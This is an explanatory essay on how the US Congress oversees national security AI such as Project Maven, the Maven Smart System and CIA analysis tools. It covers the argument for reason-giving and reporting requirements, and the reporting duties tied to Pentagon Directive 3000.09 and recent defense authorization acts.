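# Congressional Oversight of National Security AI and the Case for Reporting Requirements

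## What is national security AI, and who can check it from outside the executive?

National security AI is artificial intelligence that the military, the intelligence agencies and other government bodies use for defence, intelligence or related secret work. In the United States it ranges from software that picks out vehicles in drone video to language models that draft intelligence reports. Its use has grown quickly. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that over 100,000 people were using a single military platform for intelligence and targeting.

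Most of this work is secret, so the public cannot examine it, and the courts largely defer to the executive on national security. That leaves Congress as the main outside check. Much of what Congress learns about secret programmes comes through reporting requirements, which legally require the executive to give Congress specified information at specified times. Some legal scholars want Congress to create reporting requirements specifically for AI. Defenders of executive control reply that reports take up officials' time, risk leaks and can intrude on the President's command of the armed forces.

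### Four uses

Deputy defense secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven, the military's best-known AI programme, in April 2017 because drones and other sensors had recorded millions of hours of video, far more than analysts could watch. The software was to look for 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. Its models detect and label objects in images and video, and the labels so far number in the millions, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

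Those labels now feed the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir builds and which helps to recommend targets. It puts the labels on one map with other intelligence (179 data sources in the Middle East command's version in 2024). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that a possible target appears in a yellow box on the screen. The user selects it, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike and watches the result. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before. After a month the total was 13,000, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

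These figures measure speed and volume, not whether the targets were well chosen or whether striking them brought victory closer. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the two. The effect on civilians is also disputed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. Without strike records that the Pentagon holds, it is hard to tell whether the software caused any of the rise.

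Much less is public about AI in cyber operations. US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command's head, General Joshua M. Rudd, told senators that it uses AI in "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control", which covers both offence and defence. He added in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that many of its pilot projects already had "operational impacts", but he did not describe them.

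Intelligence analysis is the fourth use. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says nobody helped write it, while Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) has Ellis saying only that AI generated it. Ellis also promised that future AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments but not do the analysts' thinking. How much people contributed matters to a member of Congress reading such a report, but the finished text might not show it.

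### Models that advise and weapons that select

Most of this work uses classifiers and language models. A classifier takes an input, such as a frame of video, and returns a label with a score, for example "truck" at 93 per cent. It learns from hand-labelled examples and can return only the labels it was built with. A language model learns from a very large amount of text and produces text in response to a request, so the same model can summarise documents, search for patterns across thousands of detections or propose a course of action. An unnamed NGA official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition.

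A language model's mistakes can also be harder to catch than an image classifier's. If a classifier labels a bus as a missile launcher, the analyst can look at the picture, but if a language model writes a fluent, mistaken sentence based on forty documents, the analyst has to go back through them to find the error.

Neither model is a weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the Maven Smart System, a person still gives the order, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes it as a "decision support system". CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

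The value of that human decision depends on how much time the person has to make it. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director, said Army leaders wanted units that could make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. He also praised a 20-person targeting cell that had matched one of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. If a cell of 20 made a thousand decisions an hour, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. Writing about the Iran campaign, Defense One (2026) warned that faster deployment threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data.

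Even with more time, users often could not find out why the system produced a given output. Training a neural network, the kind of model behind both classifiers and language models, adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right often enough. No programmer writes the network's rules, and an engineer can inspect every number without being able to explain a particular output. A language model will give reasons if asked, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have methods that partly reveal how a network works, but these are of little help to an officer using the system. The origin of the training data can be just as obscure. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, notes that government lawyers will struggle to trace it, especially when a private contractor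 trained the model. The law professor Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, uses "double black box" to mean opaque AI used in secret decision-making.

### The committees and their tools

Four pairs of House and Senate committees share most of the oversight. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The appropriations committees decide what each agency may spend. The House foreign affairs and Senate foreign relations committees cover diplomacy, arms sales and the use of force abroad.

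The intelligence committees are the newest. Until the 1970s, subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the CIA but mostly trusted it to regulate itself. Press reports of domestic spying and of the agency's activities in Chile led to two congressional investigations in 1975, and Congress created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes the rule that came out of this period, which requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities they expect to undertake.

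AI systems cross these boundaries. NGA, which supplies Maven's imagery models, is an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon. The Maven Smart System moved in 2026 to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which the armed services committees oversee. A committee that asks about one half of the targeting process may not deal regularly with the officials who run the other half.

A statute is the strongest tool these committees have, because it binds the executive until Congress repeals it. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subject to case-by-case waivers, and requires the Pentagon to create a common framework for assessing AI models (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

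Congress has a second means of control in its power over funding, which extends even to programmes it cannot discuss in public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives only an overall request of $81.9 billion for the national intelligence programme and puts the detailed amounts in a classified annex that still has the legal status of public law. Congress can also use a clause called a funding limitation to withhold money until an agency takes a specified action.

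The Government Accountability Office (GAO) often supplies the grounds for such a clause. It is an agency of Congress, not the executive, and audits and investigates federal programmes for committees and members. In April 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services. The Maven Smart System is now a core part of that plan. After the report, the 2026 NDAA limited the plan's funding until the Secretary of Defense delivered a framework to guide investment and measure progress.

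Committees can also question officials directly. A hearing on secret work usually has a closed session and an open one. On 28 April 2026, for example, senators met the heads of Cyber Command and Special Operations Command in a secure room and then took their testimony in open session (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026, transcript). If an official refuses to appear or hand over documents, a committee can issue a subpoena, a formal order with legal force. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive is slow, however, and committees generally prefer to negotiate.

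### Reports, notifications, briefings and approval

Congress gets most of its information more routinely, through standing duties to supply it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws that a single Congress passed in 2017 and 2018. The service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* explains that a requirement binds an agency if it is in a statute, but not if it appears only in a committee's written explanation of a bill, although agencies often comply anyway to stay on good terms.

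The form of a reporting requirement determines what Congress can do with the information. A report is a written account of a programme or a period, due on a set date, and it suits questions about patterns, such as how many systems there are, what they cost and how often they failed. A notification is shorter and is triggered by an event. For example, under the 2019 NDAA, the Secretary of the Navy could waive a limit on how long a ship stays based overseas, but only by notifying the defense committees in writing and giving the factors behind the decision. Congress can thus require a notification to include a justification.

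Briefings are spoken, and agencies like them because they are quick and easier to keep secret. But they may leave little on paper for a member who was absent, or for a successor two years later. Outsiders learn even less. The Senate Intelligence Committee's public listings under *Closed Briefing* repeat the title "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters".

Prior approval is a much stronger power than advance notification, since the executive may not act until Congress has agreed. The two are easy to confuse because some laws allow an action only after the agency has notified a committee. Under those laws, the agency can proceed once it has sent the notice, even if the committee disagrees. The committee gains time to object, bargain or start on legislation.

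### Classification

Secrecy rules govern who may receive any of this. The executive classifies information at three levels, according to the harm its release could be expected to cause: "confidential" for damage to national security, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A reader needs both a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that an official who controls the information accepts that the reader requires it for a particular government task. For example, an analyst with a top secret clearance who works on North Korea has no claim to see targeting files on Iran. Officials restrict some material further, above all in special access programmes, where they decide access person by person.

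### Checks inside the executive

Agencies have internal overseers, who can usually see far more than Congress can. Agency lawyers review whether a planned use is lawful, often before it starts. Privacy and civil liberties officers examine the effects on individuals, particularly Americans. Inspectors general audit their agencies and investigate wrongdoing. All of them work within the branch they oversee, and the President or an agency head can overrule or remove many of them.

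Inspectors general work inside the executive branch but also report to Congress. Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The President appoints the CIA's inspector general, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The inspector general must send the intelligence committees a report twice a year and keep them informed of significant problems, so an internal investigation can give Congress its first sign that something is wrong.

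The other internal offices have weaker ties to Congress. Patel, who co-directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks they also have too little access and money for the job. Patel singles out the chief AI officers at the major national security agencies, who are supposed to spread the use of AI and also make sure that the tools are well tested and respect people's rights. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing for the oversight offices and have their staff answer directly to the committees.

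## Why should officials justify AI decisions to people outside the executive?

Lawyers, privacy officers and inspectors general already question officials from inside the executive. Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) makes the main argument that outsiders should question them too. Deeks starts from four things citizens of a democracy can expect of their government, which she calls public law values. Officials should obey the law (legality), run operations competently (effectiveness), answer for what goes wrong (accountability) and give reasons for what they decide (justification). She argues that secrecy already makes all four harder to secure, and that opaque AI adds to the difficulty.

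### What secrecy does to the four values

In most areas of government, people who think an agency has broken the law can sue it. When an agency's work is secret, few people know enough to sue, and judges defer to the executive when someone does, so the agency's own lawyers are largely responsible for keeping it within the law.

Effectiveness suffers because few people see a plan before it goes ahead. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's book, cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, in which the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two US destroyers. Deeks argues that if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth, Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam.

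Secrecy also hides who is responsible for an action. After a drone strike kills civilians, for example, outsiders may not know whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. The law seldom requires national security officials to give reasons for their decisions, and classification lets them decline when asked.

Deeks argues in Just Security that national security officials have the same biases as everyone else, and that working in a small, closed group makes sloppiness and groupthink more likely. These problems can arise without bad faith, and people with other jobs and ambitions are more likely to notice them.

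### What opaque models add

If a model labels a bus as a missile launcher, a strike could kill the passengers. Before an ordinary strike, a lawyer can ask the officer who proposed the target what evidence the officer weighed and why, but the lawyer cannot question a model in this way. With other AI systems, the lawyer may not know whether the training data included communications that the government collected without a required warrant. Some statutes and treaties also assume that a human will make a particular judgment, so it is unclear whether a machine may make it. Deeks points out that officials have misunderstood even simpler technology. The office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises them.

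She expects power to move from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, because engineers decide which outcomes a model should favour. If an engineer sets the detector to miss as few launchers as possible, it will also raise more false alarms, some of them triggered by buses. The engineer is then deciding how much risk to impose on civilians, though the choice may look technical.

The officials who approved the detector may not have understood this. The National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed officials at several levels who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Officials have had a good deal of practice with AI since the commission finished its work in 2021, but daily use does not teach them a tool's error rate. The few insiders who can judge a system's quality may also all think alike.

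After the strike, blame could fall on the contractor that trained the model, the officials who tested it, the commander who deployed it or the officer who accepted the label. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability": outsiders cannot see who acted, and even people with full access may disagree about who was at fault. Volvo addressed a similar problem by accepting responsibility in advance for accidents involving its self-driving cars, but few others have done the same. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, does not cover contractors. The officer may also be unable to give any reason for targeting the bus other than the label.

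Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Agencies have long relied on sources they could not fully explain, such as informants, but outsiders cannot take AI's accuracy for granted, because the evidence for it is secret. A flaw in a model also recurs wherever anyone uses it, so it can corrupt more cases than a dishonest informant would.

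### Why stating reasons changes decisions

In an earlier article, *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Deeks argues that requiring officials to give reasons can be useful even when those reasons must stay secret. Judges and regulators publish their reasons so that others can check them, but she argues that a duty to give reasons also affects the person who gives them. Much of this effect, in her view, survives when only a few people with clearances will read the reasons.

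Having to justify a decision in writing affects the decision partly through the work involved. The official must collect and compare the arguments, often with help from experts, and other offices then criticise and rewrite the draft. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because reasons that looked adequate fall short when someone tries to set them down. Having a reader also rules out some reasons altogether. Most officials would balk at an order to invade an oil-rich country if the stated purpose was to enrich the President.

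Giving reasons also constrains an official's later decisions. Deeks imagines a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, who gives secret reasons for releasing a wartime detainee. Colleagues who read those reasons will expect the same outcome in the next similar case, or an explanation if it differs. Similarly, a commander who justified a targeting model by its good results in open desert would find it awkward to use the model in a city without new tests.

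Finally, written reasons leave a record. The Obama administration's rules for targeted killing were originally top secret, but the public eventually saw them because they were in a document that campaigners could request.

Officials can justify AI decisions to Congress, among others. The 2018 NDAA requires the executive to explain to Congress the legal, factual and policy justifications for any change to US rules on using military force. Deeks thinks that even a few more duties of this kind could improve many other decisions, because officials would not know which ones Congress would ask about next. According to Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, intelligence officials call the prospect of a hearing "the threat of the green felt table". Officials may drop a plan because of this threat before anyone outside hears of it, which makes this kind of oversight powerful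 but almost impossible to measure.

That difficulty applies to Deeks's argument as a whole. She supports it with examples and reasoning about incentives, not with a measured comparison of decisions made with and without written reasons. Some of her examples also count against it. Justice Department lawyers wrote secret memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods, and other officials relied on those memoranda for several years. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war found that policymakers had not insisted on a very plausible legal case for the invasion. Officials can also give reasons merely as a formality. Someone who classifies a document may cite only "section 1.4(b)", a reference to a list of permitted grounds.

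In the first two cases the reasons existed, but their readers worked for the same government and had little incentive to reject them. This suggests that who reads the reasons matters at least as much as the duty to write them, which is an argument for including some readers from outside the executive. This matters particularly for military AI because, as Deeks notes, a general does not have to give reasons to majors. She expects the habit of giving reasons to take hold more easily among civilians.

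She also argues that giving reasons does more good in secret work than in public work. If a regulator issues a public rule without explaining it, someone will sue almost immediately. If the President secretly approves military aid to a foreign government, the public may never learn of it, so any correction has to come from the people who were told.

### Explaining a model and justifying reliance on it

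An official can justify relying on a model even if nobody knows why it labelled the bus as a launcher. The official would have to give the grounds for acting on the label, together with whatever else the officer knew, but would not have to identify the features of the image that produced it. Similarly, a police dog handler cannot say exactly what the dog smelled, but can describe its training and say how often its alerts have proved right.

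An official can justify the choice to use an AI model by explaining what it was for and why a simpler program, or an analyst with more time, would not have done the job. The official can do this without knowing how the model works internally.

People outside the executive can also examine test results, although a single accuracy figure can mislead them. A model might scan 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers, and find nine of the launchers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other vehicles. That 1 per cent is about 100 vehicles, so only nine of the roughly 109 flagged vehicles, or 8 per cent, would be launchers. An official could still truthfully tell a committee that the model classified 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. The committee would learn more by asking what share of the flagged vehicles were launchers, and whether the test used the kind of terrain where the military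 now uses the model.

Officials also decide where units may use a model, against what, and who can switch it off, and they can defend these limits. The current administration has given outsiders some terms for asking about them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs national security AI, requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, offers a practical version of this standard in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He says agencies should test a system before deployment, monitor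 it while it runs and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. An official can show whether an agency has done each of these things.

Human review is the remaining safeguard that officials can defend with evidence. They can report how long reviewers have for each decision, what reviewers see besides the model's output, and how often reviewers reject that output. If reviewers have about a minute per target and almost never reject one, the model may be very accurate or the review may be a formality, and a committee would have good reason to ask which is true.

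Good answers to all these questions would justify a policy of relying on the model, but they would not show that it was right about this particular bus. When the law requires a judgment about a particular person or place, an official also needs evidence from a source other than the model, such as a second sensor or a witness.

Officials may also give empty justifications. Deeks wants the military to tell the public why it uses AI in decisions, and perhaps how it tests its data and trains users not to defer automatically to a machine. Patel replies that such statements could be informative or boilerplate, depending on their detail, and is not optimistic. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Patel points out, gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides. If a report merely repeated that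 phrase, a congressional committee would have no specific claim to check.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Outsiders can ask for reasons only if they know there is something to ask about. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress finds out, and Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, applies the distinction to intelligence. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. For example, a committee might audit a few contracts every year. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. A committee might then hold a hearing because a losing bidder complained.

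Members of Congress generally prefer alarms to patrols. Magazinnik gives two reasons in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. Patrols are expensive, while complaints shift the cost of monitoring to interest groups. Complaints also lead members to problems their constituents care about, and members can claim credit for addressing them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress could keep agencies under control with little patrolling.

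The fire-alarm theory depends on somebody noticing a problem and raising the alarm. Johnson lists only four alarms in intelligence between the mid-1970s and 2003, including the press reports of domestic spying that led to the investigations of 1975, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The inquiries that followed took up about three years in all. For the rest of the period, oversight depended on patrols, or routine reviews, by the few members who took an interest. Johnson says alarms are rare because intelligence has few interest groups and is hard for journalists to see into. Zegart's figures support the point about interest groups. About 4 per cent of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory were concerned with foreign policy, and intelligence attracts even weaker support.

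But members get little reward for the patrols. Sanchez, a critic of US surveillance policy, observes that a member who fixes a wasteful secret programme cannot issue a press release about it.

AI is likely to further reduce the warnings that alert Congress to problems. Someone whose relative dies in an air strike knows about the strike, but not about the software that helped choose the target. An analyst may not know that a model wrote part of a report. Patel writes that members of Congress may not learn why a weapon failed, or what part an autonomous system played in civilian deaths, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that AI may weaken two informal sources of warning, leaks and quarrels between agencies. She does not say by how much, but this could happen if software replaces analysts who might have objected.

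Reporting requirements could make up for some of this. A regular report makes patrol-style oversight easier for Congress, because the agency has to gather the information. A notification works like a fire alarm that the agency must set off itself. Its weakness is that the officials with the most to hide may be the ones who decide whether a reportable event has occurred.

### The chain of command

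Defenders of executive control answer that officials already account for their AI decisions to their superiors. In NSPM-11, the White House attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out missions. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use at every level. The advantages are that someone is responsible for every decision and that this person's superior can order retraining or withdraw a faulty tool the same day, which no committee can do.

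Rascoff (2016) argues that the President and White House staff are better placed to oversee intelligence collection than the existing overseers, because they can promote effective collection while weighing the harm it can do to diplomacy, American companies and privacy. A congressional committee usually sees only some of these considerations.

Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, agrees with much of this. In his essays with Nguyen, he calls human responsibility the right approach to governing military AI and notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years. But he thinks it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that the current White House does. This is one reason he wants Congress to keep watching closely.

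The chain of command would also be insufficient under any President, because it makes officials answer only to others inside the executive. NSPM-11 makes the same agency heads responsible for both speeding up the adoption of AI and the safeguards on it. A superior who has championed a system has little incentive to look for its faults. Nguyen, who is much more favourable to the memorandum, still argues that the executive should not set the limits alone, and that the authority to set them belongs with Congress.

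### Voters and government lawyers

Officials should justify AI decisions to people outside the executive even though the chain of command ends with an elected President. One objection is that a committee chair from a single state has a weak claim to second-guess someone whom the whole country elected. James Madison, who helped draft the Constitution, did regard elections as the most important safeguard against abuse, but he also wanted "auxiliary precautions" within the government, as Johnson recalls. Secrecy makes these precautions more necessary. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, writes that citizens cannot make informed decisions about secret laws or the leaders who write them, and citizens cannot make informed decisions about secret software either.

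Voters also tend to put other issues ahead of foreign policy. In the two decades before Zegart wrote, in about 2011, it was never their most important issue in a presidential election, and in 1996 and 2000 it came last. A President in a second term will not face voters again. Telling Congress the truth can also protect elections as a check on the executive. The National Interest's *Torturing the Rule of Law* argues that when officials mislead Congress and the courts, the public votes on false information.

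A more practical objection is that government lawyers already demand reasons, with full access to classified information. Mary DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, reports that the agency lawyers who meet there as a group debate classified matters rigorously. Deeks takes this seriously and wants such lawyers involved early in decisions about AI. Yet scholars have found cases in which the group agreed that a programme was lawful but could not agree why, and government lawyers also wrote the interrogation memoranda.

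Lawyers also depend on the people they advise. Lederman told the Virginia Law Weekly panel that the job in the intelligence community had become to "give the president the intel he wants or be fired", which leaves little room for a lawyer to object. That was one participant's judgment of one administration, but any President can replace senior lawyers. Even an independent lawyer mainly judges whether a use is lawful, and a lawful use can still be a poor one if the model is unreliable or a cheaper method would work better.

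### Leaks and competition with China

Secrecy about AI often has a good purpose. An enemy could use a list of the conditions in which a targeting model fails to fool it, and each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. Congress has itself been accused of leaks. In 2002, the joint committee investigating the 11 September attacks responded to such accusations by letting the FBI investigate and polygraph it, although the FBI was one of the agencies the committee was examining.

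Deeks accepts that many operations must stay secret, so she compares giving reasons in secret with giving none, rather than with publishing them. Officials can tell a committee who tested a model, how often it errs and who may switch it off, without revealing how to defeat it. Where a written record would be unusually dangerous, they can give their reasons orally, though this loses some of the benefit of writing them down. Patel thinks the government could tell the public more about national security AI than people commonly assume, because it has already done so for surveillance. Congress required the executive to review important opinions of the surveillance court for declassification, and the redacted versions have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules.

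The last objection is that reporting will slow the United States down while China moves ahead. In NSPM-11, the White House complains that bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed AI adoption while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. Deeks concedes part of this. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which she said that the United States and its allies would need to respond to cyber attacks faster than humans can. She also warned that a clash between automated cyber tools could grow into a full conflict almost by accident.

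In such cases nobody could stop to write a justification during the attack, so officials would have to give their reasons earlier, when they decided what the tool could do without approval. Other decisions leave more time than the objection suggests. Deeks notes that even after 11 September, the Bush administration took several weeks to begin operations in Afghanistan. In NSPM-11, the White House itself requires agency heads who exempt certain AI companies from contract termination to report each exemption to two presidential assistants within 30 days, so it evidently does not consider all such paperwork incompatible with speed.

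Reports still take skilled people away from other work, and an agency that had to justify every use of a language model would have little time for anything else. How much a reporting requirement delays an agency therefore depends largely on which decisions it covers and whether officials must report before or after they act.

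## What must Congress be told about national security AI today?

The Pentagon must tell Congress about its lethal autonomous weapons, changes to its rules for them and its progress on several AI programmes. Far fewer reporting requirements cover AI that recommends targets to people, helps write intelligence reports or works in cyber operations. Most of the specific requirements come from recent NDAAs. The most detailed ones depend on Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without asking Congress.

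### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy sets conditions for building and using weapons that choose their own targets but does not ban them, although a number of news reports have described it as a ban. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal weapons of this kind.

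The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the software is. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator picks the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

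Designers of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, the standard that Patel criticised for giving no guidance. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. A commander who studied the valley and then released the drone could meet the standard even if nobody approved each tank as a target.

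The Pentagon has described its policy as stricter than this. In June 2026, an official told the news site NOTUS that the military had never used autonomous capabilities without a person "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). "In the loop" usually refers to semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person picks the target. The official may have been describing what the military has done so far, but the directive allows more autonomy than that.

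Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also be designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The second review takes place before the weapon enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, its operators have been trained and its legal review is complete. If the military later makes substantial changes to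 the algorithm or the intended targets, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews and follow only the ordinary acquisition rules. They include all semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

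In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The requirements for testing and human judgment still apply, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that the weapon meets them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

### What the Pentagon must report

Congress has attached three reporting requirements to the directive, one in each NDAA for fiscal years 2024 through 2026, and the 2026 act added others on AI more generally. The table lists the main requirements. All but the last require reporting to the defense committees (the armed services committees and the appropriations panels that fund the Pentagon).

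| Law | Trigger | Deadline | What Congress receives | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 NDAA, section 251 | A change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the change | A description of the change and the reasons for it | None stated |
| FY2025 NDAA, section 1066 | The calendar | 31 December each year from 2025 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | 31 December 2029 |
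| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | A waiver of the directive | 30 days after the waiver | A written notice with the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration | None stated |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1513 | The calendar | 16 June 2026 | An update on security rules for AI contractors | One update |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1533 | Milestones in the assessment of AI models | 30 days after each milestone | A briefing | Assessment team ends 31 December 2030 |
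| FY2026 NDAA, section 1534 | The calendar | 1 August 2026 | A briefing on isolated environments for trying out AI | One briefing |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1535 | The calendar | 31 January 2027 | A report on advanced AI | Steering committee ends 31 December 2027 |

Under the 2024 law, Congress learned when the rules changed, but not which weapons officials had approved under them. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials were "tight-lipped publicly" about those approvals. The 2025 law therefore requires a comprehensive list of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the Secretary of Defense chose which periods the first report would cover, and each later report covers the time since the previous one. The report can be unclassified, with a classified annex.

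*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver without waiting for the annual report. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex, so members and staff can at least discuss the basic facts outside a secure room. The law also adds legal reviews to the annual report.

Suppose the Navy wants to use an armed drone boat that finds and attacks enemy vessels by itself. If the senior officials approve it on 4 January 2027, the Pentagon need not list it until the annual report due on 31 December. If the deputy secretary waives the review that day instead, the committees must have a notice by 3 February. It makes sense for Congress to hear sooner about a weapon that skipped the review than about one that passed it. In either case, the boat could already be at sea when Congress learns of it. None of the three laws requires the Pentagon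 to tell Congress before it acts, so they delay commanders little but give members no chance to object first.

Under two of the three laws, the Pentagon must explain why it changed the directive and why it granted a waiver. Accounts of the 2024 law differ on how the Pentagon must explain a change to the directive. The Congressional Research Service describes a notification, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes a briefing. The difference matters because a briefing may leave little on paper.

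Basumallik and colleagues also find a gap in the waiver notice. The Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it does not have to notify the committees again if it extends the waiver. Later annual reports might not mention an old waiver, because each report covers only the period since the last one. If the Navy kept renewing a six-month waiver for its boat, the committees could believe the waiver had expired. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, still considers the notice a small but critical step. He points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025), though, that the law does not limit which weapons can receive a waiver.

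### Assessing models and planning for advanced AI

Section 1533 covers much more of the Pentagon's AI than the laws on weapons do. It creates a team under the chief digital and AI officer to develop a standard way of assessing the models the department uses. The team must set standards for performance, documentation, testing and security, and base how closely it examines a model on the risk of the model's final use. It has until 1 June 2027 to finish this framework, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

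Congress set no minimum performance standard for models. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because standards in a statute go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of the long timetable and of undefined terms such as "governance structures", which make the team's progress hard to judge. Companies release new models many times a year. In NSPM-11, the White House also ordered agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026, so they could adopt the newest models quickly. The Pentagon could therefore be buying under the new procedures for eight months before the assessment framework is due.

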